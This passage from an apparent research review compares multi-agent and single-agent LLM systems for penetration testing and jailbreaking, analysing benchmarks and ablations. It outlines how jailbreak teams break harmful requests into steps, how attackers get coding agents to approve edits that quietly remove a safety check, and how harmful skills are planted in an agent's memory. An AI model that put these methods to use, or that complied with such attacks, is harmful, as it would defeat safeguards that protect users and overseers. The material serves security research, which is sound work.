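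*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems, because its agents ran their own commands and carried no memory between runs. In each setup, GPT-5 attempted 30 web challenges three times. It succeeded in 45 of 90 runs alone, 50 with an evaluator, and 53 with an evaluator and a planner. All three versions solved 19 of the challenges at least once. The tasks and roles differed from CAESAR's, but the gain of 9 percentage points from adding both roles suggests that dividing the work makes the attacker somewhat more reliable, and gives little reason to expect a gain of 35.

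### Inconsistencies in the CAESAR data

The CAESAR paper reports some success rates inconsistently. The text gives Grok-4's team a rate of 1.0 on one memory-corruption task and 0.8 on one reverse-engineering task, but the tables give 0.6 and 0.4. Two tables also give different rates for DeepSeek-R1's team on three of the tasks.

The comparison between models has a more serious problem. On all 25 tasks, the Validator's average score for Gemini 2.5's team is exactly 5 points below GPT-5's, Grok-4's is exactly 6 points above GPT-5's, and DeepSeek-R1's is exactly 4 below. Apart from rounding, the average times for these three teams are 1.10, 0.88 and 1.22 times GPT-5's on every task. Separate experiments would not produce such regular differences. These scores and times look as if someone calculated them from GPT-5's results, and Qi and colleagues don't explain the pattern. The success rates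 follow no such simple rule, but this problem makes them weak evidence that the gain holds across four models.

In a second experiment, the data also conflict with the conclusion. A team and a single agent each spent ten rounds trying to talk a simulated executive into revealing three secrets. Qi and colleagues' table shows that the team obtained 14 secrets and the single agent 7, but that the executive detected the team in six rounds and the single agent in only two. Yet they conclude that the team obtained more secrets with a lower risk of detection.

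If the GPT-5 success rates are accurate, a team with a filtered memory can solve many of these tasks without human help, and it improves a great deal when it returns to the same target. The rates don't show how much of this depends on having five roles.

### Parallel workers that barely communicate

In the simplest pattern, several agents attack the same target at once, and each plans, acts and checks on its own. Their only contact may be a signal to stop once one of them succeeds, or a short list of findings they can all read. CTFSOLVER, one of 13 systems that Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, comes close to this design.

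Since each worker sees its own evidence in full, little gets lost in summaries, and one worker's misunderstanding doesn't mislead the others. However, the workers repeat each other's work, because each has to explore the target from the beginning. If they exchange nothing, they are equivalent to a single attacker making several attempts.

Sharing findings can cut repeated work. If one worker reports that a login page is a dead end, the rest can try other routes. But if the report is wrong, they may all abandon a route that would have worked, whereas independent workers might still have tried it.

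## Do hacking teams beat a single agent in independent comparisons?

The people who build hacking teams usually test them too, and they tend to conclude that teamwork helps. For example, Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) write in *xOffense* that teams with structured roles "consistently improve reliability". Their team keeps the three phases of an earlier one, VulnBot, but it runs on a model trained for penetration testing and gives its agents hints about the target. Comparing it with VulnBot therefore can't show what the team structure adds.

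*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found that 28% of the papers it reviewed compare a system with other agent systems, and only 9% compare it with a plain language model. Two studies from early 2026 tested existing hacking systems on the same tasks and models. In the larger study, a team came first, but two ordinary coding agents beat most of the specialised systems.

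### Thirteen frameworks on 22 tasks

In April 2026, Peng and colleagues published a test of 13 open-source frameworks on 22 web challenges from the XBOW benchmark. Every framework ran on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, and attempted each challenge twice. The researchers cleared the agents' history before each run, so nothing carried over between attempts, unlike in CAESAR's tests.

Recovering the hidden string earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one. With nine easy, nine medium and four hard challenges, the maximum was

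$$2\,(9\times 2+9\times 3+4\times 5)=130.$$

As controls, Peng and colleagues used two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code. They gave each one simple instructions and a basic set of tools, and ran both on the DeepSeek model. The last column of the table converts the points back into successful runs:

| System | Type in these runs | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Successful runs (of 44) |
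|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1ao | Team | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Comp | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 | 29 |
| **Kimi CLI (control)** | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 | 29 |
| **Claude Code (control)** | Single agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 | 27 |
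| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 | 23 |
| newmapta | Team | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | Team | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 | 20 |
| Cruiser | Team | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| CHYing | Team | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Team | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 | 13 |
| VulnBot | Team | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| PentestGPT | Unclear | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

XBow-Comp and CyberStrikeAI each include a second agent, but neither system called it in these runs, so Peng and colleagues count both as single agents. They leave PentestGPT out of their single-agent group, while T Y and Nath include it in theirs.

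Both controls scored higher than nine of the 13 frameworks. The nine clear teams averaged 55 points, the three single-agent frameworks 67, and the controls about 70. However, the teams' scores ranged from 27 to 88, so having several agents is a weak predictor of how well a system will do.

Two of the frameworks run on the same coding agents as the controls, so their comparisons are closer. XBow-Comp adds security instructions and a knowledge base to Kimi CLI, and scored 77 against the control's 72. Tinyctfer adds its own tools and procedures to Claude Code, and scored 68 against the control's 69. Tinyctfer's agent had to test for vulnerabilities through Python scripts, whereas the control could send a request from the command line and see the raw response immediately.

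The best teams' lead is smaller when counted in successful runs than in points. LuaN1ao had only one more success than the Kimi CLI control in 44 runs, but it finished 11 points higher because more of its successes were on hard challenges. CTFSOLVER had five more successes than the control, a gap that chance could explain. The control's score is also slightly uncertain. The paper's table of running times lists different numbers of successes for it, and those numbers would give it 76 points.

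The frameworks also had unequal budgets, because Peng and colleagues mostly kept each one's own limit on rounds to avoid cutting off attacks that were about to succeed. This is a reasonable way to compare finished products, but it gives some designs more attempts than others.

### How the two best teams work

In CTFSOLVER, one agent first explores the website and another extracts useful details, such as usernames, from the pages. The system then runs ready-made tests for a few known vulnerabilities. If these fail, a planner lists several weaknesses the site might have, and the system starts a separate agent to investigate each one. These agents have the same configuration, and each gets at most 30 rounds. As soon as one recovers the hidden string, the system can stop the others.

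Peng and colleagues describe this stage as more like several independent single agents than close collaboration. The agents don't discuss their progress or wait for one another, so they can't give each other conflicting advice. CTFSOLVER is still a team because the planner decides what each agent should try. But much of the benefit could come from making several fresh attempts, and the researchers didn't give either control enough restarts to use as many tokens as CTFSOLVER.

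The published token counts suggest that CTFSOLVER isn't especially expensive. On the medium challenges it solved, it made more than twice as many model calls as XBow-Comp (111 against 47) but used almost the same number of tokens (1.54 million against 1.52 million). A single agent sends its growing history to the model with every call, while CTFSOLVER's agents each start with a short history. However, these averages leave out failed runs, which can be expensive. When Dhakal and colleagues tested the coding agent Codex on GPT-5, an unsolved task cost $0.51 on average and a solved one $0.15.

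LuaN1ao's agents work together much more closely, through two shared graphs. The task graph holds the plan and links each subtask to the ones it depends on. A planner creates this graph, an executor carries out the subtasks, and other agents add new routes when one fails. The causal graph links evidence to a hypothesis, the hypothesis to a suspected vulnerability, and the vulnerability to a possible attack, and gives each link a confidence level. After each subtask, a reviewing agent checks the results and their supporting evidence.

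Because the graphs store facts and their connections in a fixed format, agents lose less information than when they describe their findings to each other in prose. This should help most when an attack depends on several earlier discoveries, and LuaN1ao had the most successes on hard challenges, three in eight runs. But it solved fewer easy challenges than either control. On one easy challenge, it gained extra privileges and then kept trying to gain more, ignoring information it had already collected from the homepage that showed where the answer was. It also took about 54 minutes per solved easy or medium challenge, while the controls averaged between 5 and 17 minutes.

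One medium challenge required the attacker to combine two vulnerabilities. Only five of 30 runs succeeded, one each by CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao, SickHackShark and the two controls. Peng and colleagues credit LuaN1ao's and SickHackShark's successes to the explicit records these systems keep of earlier findings, partly because both systems also recognised in their failed runs that the vulnerabilities had to be combined. They consider CTFSOLVER's success a coincidence, since one of its agents had uploaded a file to the website and another agent, stuck on its own task, used the file as a clue. With two runs per system, it is hard to be confident about either explanation.

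### Why the other teams scored badly

More than 15 people spent over four months reading the logs from these experiments and found that some teams hardly used their extra agents. CHYing, for example, has one agent that writes scripts and another that operates security tools, but its main agent rarely called the tool operator. CHYing's planner usually proposed two plans, but the main agent often followed only the one with the higher stated confidence.

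H-Pentest had the opposite problem. Three planners could advise its executor at the same stage, one on the overall plan, one on immediate changes and one on the details of an attack. Their suggestions sometimes conflicted, and the executor sometimes followed one kind of advice too closely.

Other teams lost information between agents. When the executor in sub-agent-autopt failed, it gave the planner too little information about what had happened, so the planner often assigned nearly the same task again. The system needed 801 tool calls for its only success on a hard challenge. In Cruiser, an agent checked only every sixth round for important findings to share, and could easily miss anything that appeared in between.

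These explanations are plausible, but Peng and colleagues based them on logs and didn't test them by repairing the communication in a weak team and running it again. Many of the faults they found could also affect a single agent. CHYing cut its history to the latest ten messages, and H-Pentest began summarising its history at just 6,400 tokens. CHYing's developers wrote a function for saving successful findings but never gave the agents access to it. CHYing also produced a false hidden string on nine challenges, once because its monitoring code mistook a placeholder for the answer.

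Cruiser scored low because its agents relied so heavily on example passwords in its knowledge base that they often failed to log in. Without the knowledge base, Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57 with the same team of agents.

Peng and colleagues also removed the knowledge bases from five other frameworks. CyberStrikeAI rose from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest from 48 to 49, while XBow-Comp fell from 77 to 71. CTFSOLVER fell from 88 to 84, because its library had contained a working test for the vulnerability in one challenge. LuaN1ao rose from 83 to 90, which put it ahead of CTFSOLVER. But LuaN1ao had consulted its knowledge base in only half of its runs, usually once per run, so much of its seven-point gain may be due to chance. Differences of this size between frameworks may be too.

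Giving an agent more tools made little difference. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115.

### The same two systems on other models

Peng and colleagues also ran CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp on four other models. These are the total scores out of 130:

| Model | CTFSOLVER (team) | XBow-Comp (single agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner v3.2 | 91 | 68 |
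| DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

The team did better on four of the five models, which is stronger evidence for the team than the original result alone. However, some of the gaps come from the software's rules for ending a run, and changing those rules could change the comparison. XBow-Comp ends a run whenever the model replies without calling a tool, which GPT-5.2 sometimes did after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed. In CTFSOLVER, Gemini was close to solving some challenges when its agents reached their 30-round limit.

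The gap in the number of successful runs was smallest with the strongest model, Opus 4.6, where CTFSOLVER succeeded 38 times and XBow-Comp 37 times. On a few of the harder challenges, Opus also called XBow-Comp's second agent, which DeepSeek had not called, so the system worked as a team. On one of these, the second agent worked on a vulnerability in a fresh context, without the main agent's long record of failed attempts, and solved the challenge.

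A better model also made up for missing memory structures. Running on DeepSeek-Chat, XBow-Comp, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI all failed the medium challenge that combined two vulnerabilities. When Peng and colleagues switched them to Opus 4.6, all three solved it reliably.

### Five systems on four models

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined whether the design of a hacking system matters less as models improve. In this study, published in February, they ran five systems on all 104 XBOW tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the best of three trials:

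| System | Type according to the study | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent | Team | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 |
| VulnBot | Team | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Cochise | Team | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
| PentestGPT | Assistant for a human tester | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 |
| AutoPT | Single agent | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 |

Teams took the top two places with every model. On average, the three teams led the other two systems by 8 points with GPT-4o and by 5 points with GPT-5. But AutoPT is the only system here designed as an autonomous single agent, and one example is hard to generalize from. The labels are also debatable, since T Y and Nath classify Cochise as a single agent.

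Deng and colleagues emphasise that the systems became more alike. They measure the gap between the best and worst systems as a share of the worst score:

$$\frac{39-27}{27}\approx 44\%\ \text{with GPT-4o},\qquad \frac{49-40}{40}=22.5\%\ \text{with GPT-5}.$$

This relative gap halved, but the gap in percentage points shrank only from 12 to 9. The study later tested PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot on newer models with extended reasoning, and the gap was 11 points on GPT-5.2 and 9 on Claude Opus 4.5. Better models raised every system's score, so the same gap in points became smaller in relative terms.

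A second benchmark, 13 practice machines that the attacker must take over completely, gives weaker support for convergence. Deng and colleagues report that the range narrowed from 4–6 machines with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5. This comparison leaves out Cochise, which took over four machines with every model. Including it makes the GPT-5 range 4–8, wider than with GPT-4o.

Their explanation for the convergence is still reasonable. Like HPTSA's manager, the narrow roles and summaries in these systems partly made up for older models' trouble with complicated instructions and long texts, and newer models need less of this help. *PACE* (2026) cites a similar result from research on tasks other than hacking. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of agents with tools and found that using several agents helped less as the underlying model improved, and hurt performance once the model's baseline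 performance passed about 45%.

### Failures of tools and failures of planning

To find out why the five systems failed, Deng and colleagues examined 200 unsuccessful attempts, 40 per system. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out, for example because it lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax or misread the output. The researchers argue that ordinary engineering can fix these problems.

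The other 58% were failures of planning or memory. Some agents forgot passwords they had found. Others pursued one route for too long, or kept collecting information without acting on it. Some completed each stage of an attack but couldn't connect them. Better tools don't solve these problems, because the agent already has what it needs but doesn't use it well.

The mix of failures depends on the length of the attack. XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps, and 68% of failures on them were problems with tools. The study's third benchmark, GOAD, is a simulated company network of five computers where a successful attack takes five to ten steps. On GOAD, 79% of failures involved planning or memory.

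Comparisons of teams with single agents need to account for tools, which alone can produce most of the differences between systems on short tasks. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the missing tool documentation and instructions, without adding an agent, its XBOW score with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38%. VulnBot, the best team on that model, had scored 39%.

Deng and colleagues then built a single agent, PentestGPT v2, to address both kinds of failure. It has standard interfaces for 38 security tools, a database of findings outside the model's context, and a tree of possible attack routes. It scores the difficulty of each route by

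$$D=0.3\,\hat H+0.3\,(1-E)+0.2\,C+0.2\,(1-S),$$

where $\hat H$ is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open routes, $E$ is the strength of the evidence, $C$ is the share of the model's context already used, and $S$ is the success rate on that route so far. Below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the vulnerability. Above 0.6, it gathers more information, and in between the model chooses. It abandons a route that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

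Suppose a route appears to be the longest one open ($\hat H=1$), rests on speculation ($E=0.3$) and has failed three times. The formula smooths the success rate, so three failures give $S=0.2$ rather than 0. If the agent has used 70% of its context, the difficulty is $0.3+0.21+0.14+0.16=0.81$, and the agent gives up on the route. CAESAR assigns a similar choice to a separate role, but here one agent makes it using the formula.

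The researchers added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The last two rows show the strongest teams on the same model:

| System | XBOW tasks (%) | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD computers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single agent | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| + tools | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty score and attack tree | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| + memory (full PentestGPT v2) | 85 | 12 | 4 |
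| VulnBot | 56 | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 61 | 9 | 2 |

The plain single agent, the study's closest thing to a proper control, had only a command line and a simple loop, yet it came within seven points of the best team on XBOW and matched both teams on GOAD. The full system's much larger lead needs more caution, because its developers ran the comparison and the older systems kept their original tools. Even so, the tools added nothing on GOAD, while the attack tree and the memory each raised the total by one computer. A single agent can therefore reduce failures of planning and memory without dividing the work among several agents.

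Dhakal and colleagues' results suggest that much of PentestGPT v2's lead on XBOW comes from comparing it with weak competitors. Their unmodified copy of Codex, running GPT-5.2, averaged 79.8%. PentestGPT v2 averaged 83%, and its published score of 85% was from its best trial.

On GPT-5, Codex's single-pass average was 18 points above the highest score among the five older systems, even though their scores are the best of three trials. Dhakal and colleagues had repaired about 40 of the tasks before running them, and the budgets differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the 18-point gap is twice the gap between the best and worst of the five. Choosing a good general-purpose agent seems to matter more than choosing between these teams and single agents.

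Specialised instructions didn't help Codex solve more tasks. It solved 70 tasks in each of two passes with its default instructions, 64 and 58 with detailed security instructions, and 60 and 68 with a broader security prompt.

### Larger targets and newer models

Both early-2026 studies rely heavily on XBOW, where every task has a known solution and a single application to attack. A real tester may have to search hundreds of systems, some with no exploitable weakness. Teams might be more useful there because their members could search different places at once and keep separate records. Short tasks with one hidden string are poorly suited to measuring this advantage.

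GOAD is a small step towards a realistic network, but it has only five computers, far fewer than most companies have, and nobody was defending them. A single agent, PentestGPT v2, has the best result on it, reaching four of the five. Cochise, built for this type of network, reached two with GPT-5.

Another concern is that a model may have seen public solutions to a task during training. PentestGPT v2 avoided most of this risk in a live 2025 competition, where the machines were newly released and solutions stayed private until the season ended. It took over 10 of the 13 machines: all eight easy and medium ones, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two in the hardest category. It ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. This shows that a single agent can handle unfamiliar targets, but no team of agents attempted the same machines under the same conditions.

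The models in both studies are also out of date. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 99 of the 104 XBOW tasks in at least one of two passes. A team could solve at most five more, so XBOW can no longer show much difference between good systems.

Dhakal and colleagues (July 2026) compared Codex with other systems' published scores and didn't rerun those systems. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (September 2026) mentions a more controlled result, in which a system called CHECKMATE raised the success rate by more than 20% and cut costs by more than half with the model held fixed. It is unclear whether this favours teams. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists CHECKMATE as multi-agent, while T Y and Nath describe it as a single planning agent. According to the survey, CHECKMATE combines a language model with a symbolic planner, a conventional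 program that works out a sequence of steps from formal rules. Its gains may therefore come from better planning software rather than a second model.

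## Which roles help, and why does dividing the work sometimes hurt?

Researchers usually measure what a role contributes by removing it and running the attack again. The result is easy to misread because removing an agent also removes the work it did. If the attack succeeds less often without the planner, then planning helped, but the attacking agent might have planned equally well by itself.

### Adding Mastermind's roles one at a time

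*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak team called Mastermind. Its planner breaks a harmful request into steps and notes how the target should react to each. The executor writes the next message based on the plan and the conversation so far. After each reply, the controller checks whether the target reacted as planned. If it didn't, the controller explains what went wrong and the executor rewrites the message. After several failed rewrites, the controller ends the attempt and the planner starts again.

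Before attacking its real target, Mastermind builds a strategy library by practising on Llama 3.3 70B with 200 separate requests. A distiller agent reads the successful conversations, writes down the general idea behind each, and merges duplicates. For a new request, the system looks up strategies that worked on similar ones and gives the planner a combination of them. If the attack fails, the system changes the combination and tries again.

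On 200 HarmBench requests to GPT-5, Mastermind's attack success rate (ASR) was 60%, compared with 44% for X-Teaming. Li and colleagues then took 50 of the requests and added Mastermind's parts one by one:

| Configuration | ASR on GPT-5 (%) | Requests broken (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 30 | 15 |
| + planner | 46 | 23 |
| + controller | 56 | 28 |
| + strategy library | 66 | 33 |

The full team broke more than twice as many requests as the executor alone, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The effect of each addition is less certain, because the controller and the library account for only five requests each.

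The controller and the library also bring extra attempts. Every rewrite the controller orders is another message to the target, and the library comes with a search that restarts after a failure. The planner, as described, adds no attempts of its own, so its 16 points are the best evidence here that a role can improve the attack itself. But Li and colleagues didn't test an executor that wrote its own plan first.

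The library's contribution is also unclear. In a separate experiment on library size, Mastermind succeeded on about 36% of requests with an empty library and 66% with a full one, which would mean the library adds 30 points rather than 10. The version that scored 56% could revise its plan after a failure, and perhaps the version with the empty library couldn't, but Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

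### Checks that help on later attacks

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that attacks two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The team stores explanations of why an attack worked, whereas Mastermind's library stores the strategies that worked. One explanation is that an agent may approve a series of harmless-looking edits without noticing that together they remove a safety check.

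A lead agent, the researcher, directs four others. The hypothesizer proposes an explanation and states in advance what evidence would refute it. The attack designer writes an attack to test the explanation. After the attack runs, the reflector checks the explanation against the record and marks the explanation as confirmed, refuted or undecided. Every ten rounds, a critic with a fresh context audits everything the team has collected, looking for gaps, poor explanations, and attacks that succeeded only by exploiting the judge.

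An explanation enters the final collection after at least three confirmations, one of which must come from a successful attack. Its smoothed confirmation rate must also reach 0.6:

$$\frac{n_{\text{conf}}+1}{n_{\text{obs}}+2}\ \ge\ 0.6,$$

where $n_{\text{conf}}$ is the number of confirmations and $n_{\text{obs}}$ the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations and no refutations give 0.8. Three confirmations and two refutations give 4/7, or 0.57, which isn't enough.

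Mao and colleagues then froze the collection and tested it on new cases, with one attack per case and no feedback. This is a cleaner ablation than Mastermind's, because no version of the team got extra attempts in the final test. They ran it in 18 settings, which combine two coding agents, three underlying models and three benchmarks. The middle column of the table gives the results for Claude Code running MiniMax-M2.7 on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents that operate a computer:

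| Version of the team | ASR in one setting (%) | Average ASR over 18 settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 75.6 | 47.0 |
| Without the refutation check | 56.7 | 33.6 |
| Without the critic | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Without repeated confirmation | 73.3 | 43.0 |

The refutation check was the most valuable part, and removing it lowered success in all 18 settings. The check is a rule, not an agent. It requires the team to say beforehand what evidence would prove it wrong and then look for that evidence. The reflector applies the rule, but a single attacker could apply it too.

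Mao and colleagues call the last version in the table "without memory", although its agents could still read the shared records. It lacked only the rule requiring repeated confirmation, so it added an explanation to the collection after a single success. The small drop is therefore weak evidence about the value of shared memory.

The results for the critic come closest to showing that a separate agent with a fresh context helps. In the middle column's setting, removing the critic hardly changed the success rate during the search (74.0% with it and 72.5% without), but success on new cases fell by 17.8 percentage points. Without the critic, the team apparently kept more explanations that fitted only the cases it had already seen.

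But the critic's value varied a lot. In five of the 18 settings, removing it didn't lower the success rate, and in three of those the rate rose slightly. The critic helped most on AgentHazard, where removing it lowered the success rate by an average of 13 points for Claude Code and 11 for Codex. No version had the researcher do the same audit in its own context, so the experiment can't separate the value of auditing from that of a fresh context.

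The whole team's lead over other methods is also smaller than it looks. It scored 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the strongest baseline, but its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most baselines generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues also used Qwen for their team, to attack Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it tied with the best of these baselines on AgentHazard, at 70%, and led by 11 points on the second benchmark and one point on the third.

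### A weak planner can be worse than none

A bad plan can do more damage than a bad message because every later step depends on the plan. For example, Fang and colleagues' *Jailbreak Foundry* uses a team of agents to rebuild published attacks. A planner reads a paper and writes a detailed specification, a coder turns the specification into a program, and an auditor checks the program and sends it back if something is wrong.

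Fang and colleagues tested these roles on three attacks of differing complexity. They either removed a role or gave it to a weaker model, Kimi-K2.5. The table shows how often the rebuilt attack succeeded (%):

| Team | GTA (complex) | ReNeLLM (medium) | PUZZLED (simple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 100 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| Weaker planner | 46 | 54 | 82 |
| No planner | 94 | 58 | 72 |
| Weaker auditor | 98 | 66 | 78 |
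| No auditor | 98 | 56 | 74 |

On GTA, the team did very well without a planner and badly with a weak one. A weaker coder changed the success rate much less, by between −8.4 and +4.8 points across the three attacks.

The team's rules probably explain why the weak planner did so much harm. The coder treats the specification as the source of truth. The auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and consults the attack's original code only where the specification leaves a detail unspecified. The auditor can therefore miss a mistake that the planner put in the specification. If the coder corrected the mistake, the auditor would have grounds to reject the correction. Without a planner, the coder could presumably work directly from the paper and the original code.

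The weak planner did no damage on PUZZLED, perhaps because PUZZLED is so simple that a planner has little to get wrong. On ReNeLLM, it did only four points worse than no planner. But the experiment ran each combination only once, so a single unlucky specification could have caused the collapse on GTA.

Mastermind gives some further support. It succeeded on about 65% of requests to GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as its planner, but only about 30% with Llama 3.3 70B. The lower rate was the same as the executor's alone, even though the system still had its controller and library. The controller checks each reply against the plan, so it can't do much about a plan that was wrong from the start.

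When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between attacks in MT-JailBench, changing the message writer weakened the attacks most, so the planner may not be the most important role in every team.

### What a second agent can add

An agent that checks its own work usually has all the reasoning behind that work in its context. If it settled on a wrong idea early, its later reasoning supports that idea. A second agent that sees only the result has less reason to accept it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites Tsui's work on 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. This blind spot affected 64.5% of errors on average.

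Song tested whether a fresh context is enough to fix this. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs and documents, each containing five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real:

| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, seeing only the finished work | 28.6 |
| Fresh session, also seeing the original instructions | 23.8 |
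| Original session, one review | 27.1 |
| Original session, second review | 21.7 |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. A fresh context may therefore mainly prevent the decline that comes with repeated self-review. However, Song excluded a run of the single review because its records couldn't be verified, and including it would have made the difference between the fresh and single reviews significant.

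Assigning a role to a different model may help more than assigning it to the same model in a different context. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) covers pipelines in which one model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model can then revise it. A model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it did so by rejecting many answers, including 35% of the correct ones. Only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for a reviewer from a different model family, which was the only reviewer to raise accuracy significantly.

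Self-review did little damage mainly because the answering model usually didn't follow it. After 18 mistaken rejections, the model kept its correct answer 15 times and switched to a wrong one three times. If it had always followed the reviewer, accuracy would have been lower than with no reviewer. Mistaken reviews could also hurt attacker teams that run the same model in every role, especially if their agents follow advice more readily.

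Separate agents can also have narrower instructions. A specialist in one kind of vulnerability doesn't need instructions about the others. HPTSA's success rate halved when Zhu and colleagues replaced its specialists with generic agents. A single attacker could get some of the same benefit by loading each set of instructions only when needed.

### What handovers cost

Each time one agent passes work to another, it has to decide what the other needs to know. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a simple baseline in which agents work in a chain, and each receives the original task and the previous agent's message but no earlier messages. If the first agent discovers something that only the fourth can use, the second and third must both pass it on, even though it may look irrelevant to them.

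An invented example shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose an agent working alone completes an attack 60% of the time. A checker catches half of its failures and allows one retry, which again has a 60% chance of success. The success rate rises to

$$0.6+0.4\times0.5\times0.6=0.72.$$

Now suppose the work passes between agents four times. Each handover keeps all the necessary facts 95% of the time, and the attack fails if any are lost. The success rate becomes

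$$0.72\times0.95^4\approx0.59,$$

which is slightly worse than the agent working alone. With only two handovers, it would be about 65%, and the checker would still be worth having.

More generally, if an agent alone succeeds with probability $p$, the checker catches a share $c$ of failures, and each of $h$ handovers keeps the facts with probability $r$, the team's success rate is

$$P=r^h\,p\,\big(1+(1-p)\,c\big).$$

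The checker multiplies the success rate by $1+(1-p)c$. This factor is 1.2 for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but only 1.05 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. A single handover that works 95% of the time would cancel the stronger agent's gain. Dividing the work can therefore help a weak model but hurt a strong one, even if the checker and the handovers are equally good in both cases.

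The losses depend heavily on how the agents share information. If each handover preserved the facts 99% of the time, the team with four handovers would succeed about 69% of the time. Shared files, as in MAPTA, or a structured record of evidence, as in LuaN1ao, can reduce the losses.

The example optimistically assumes that the checker never rejects a success. If it also sent back 35% of successful results and the agent started again each time, the success rate before accounting for handovers would be about 64% instead of 72%. Some tasks hardly need a checker. An agent trying to recover a hidden string can tell whether it has succeeded, so it could retry every failure without help and succeed 84% of the time in two independent attempts. A checker should be more useful for jailbreaks, where success is harder to recognise.

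Roles can conflict even when no information is lost. In the logs of H-Pentest, three planners gave its executor incompatible advice. Deciding which advice to follow is extra work that a single attacker doesn't have. A fixed order of authority settles such conflicts, but in *Jailbreak Foundry* it may have kept the planner's mistakes from being corrected.

### The value of a role and the value of a separate agent

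Most ablations measure the effect of leaving a job undone. One example is *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which attacks agents that save reusable procedures, called skills, from past conversations. Its team, SARGE, tries to make such an agent save a harmful skill and use it later. An orchestrator directs three attackers: one plants the skill, one makes it more harmful, and one reinforces it so that the agent keeps using it. A judge then tests the agent in a new session.

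After an attack by the full team, the agent gave harmful replies to 19.2% of later requests that looked harmless, compared with 6.5% for an agent that nobody had attacked. The attack therefore added 12.7 percentage points. These are the results when Kim and colleagues removed one attacker at a time:

| Team | Harmful replies (%) | Increase over the unattacked agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 19.2 | 12.7 |
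| Without the attacker that makes the skill more harmful | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Without the attacker that reinforces the skill | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Without the attacker that plants the skill | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Planting the skill accounts for most of the effect. The attacker that makes the skill more harmful adds only one point, although Kim and colleagues say it makes the harmful replies more severe, which this measure doesn't capture. Each ablation removed a whole stage of the attack, and no other attacker took it over. The results show which stages matter, but a single attacker might have carried out all three equally well.

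PAIR, a single attacker, got harmful replies to 33.6% of the requests, with up to four attempts at each. But PAIR could keep rewriting a request until the agent complied, while SARGE depends on a skill that the agent saved earlier, so comparing their results doesn't directly test one attacker against a team.

Outside security, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested having one model take over every role. A program gave the model each role's instructions in turn and kept everything in one conversation. On seven benchmarks, including ones for coding, mathematics, and planning with tools, the single model performed about as well as separate agents running the same model. It also cost less because it didn't have to process the shared text again for each agent. Most of the roles' value therefore didn't depend on using separate agents.

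The paper also proves that the two arrangements are equivalent under certain conditions, including that each agent in the team sees the same full history as the single model would. If both receive the same text and instructions at every step, they have the same chance of producing each reply. The result therefore doesn't cover teams of different models, or teams that deliberately withhold information from an agent, as Mao and colleagues do with their critic.

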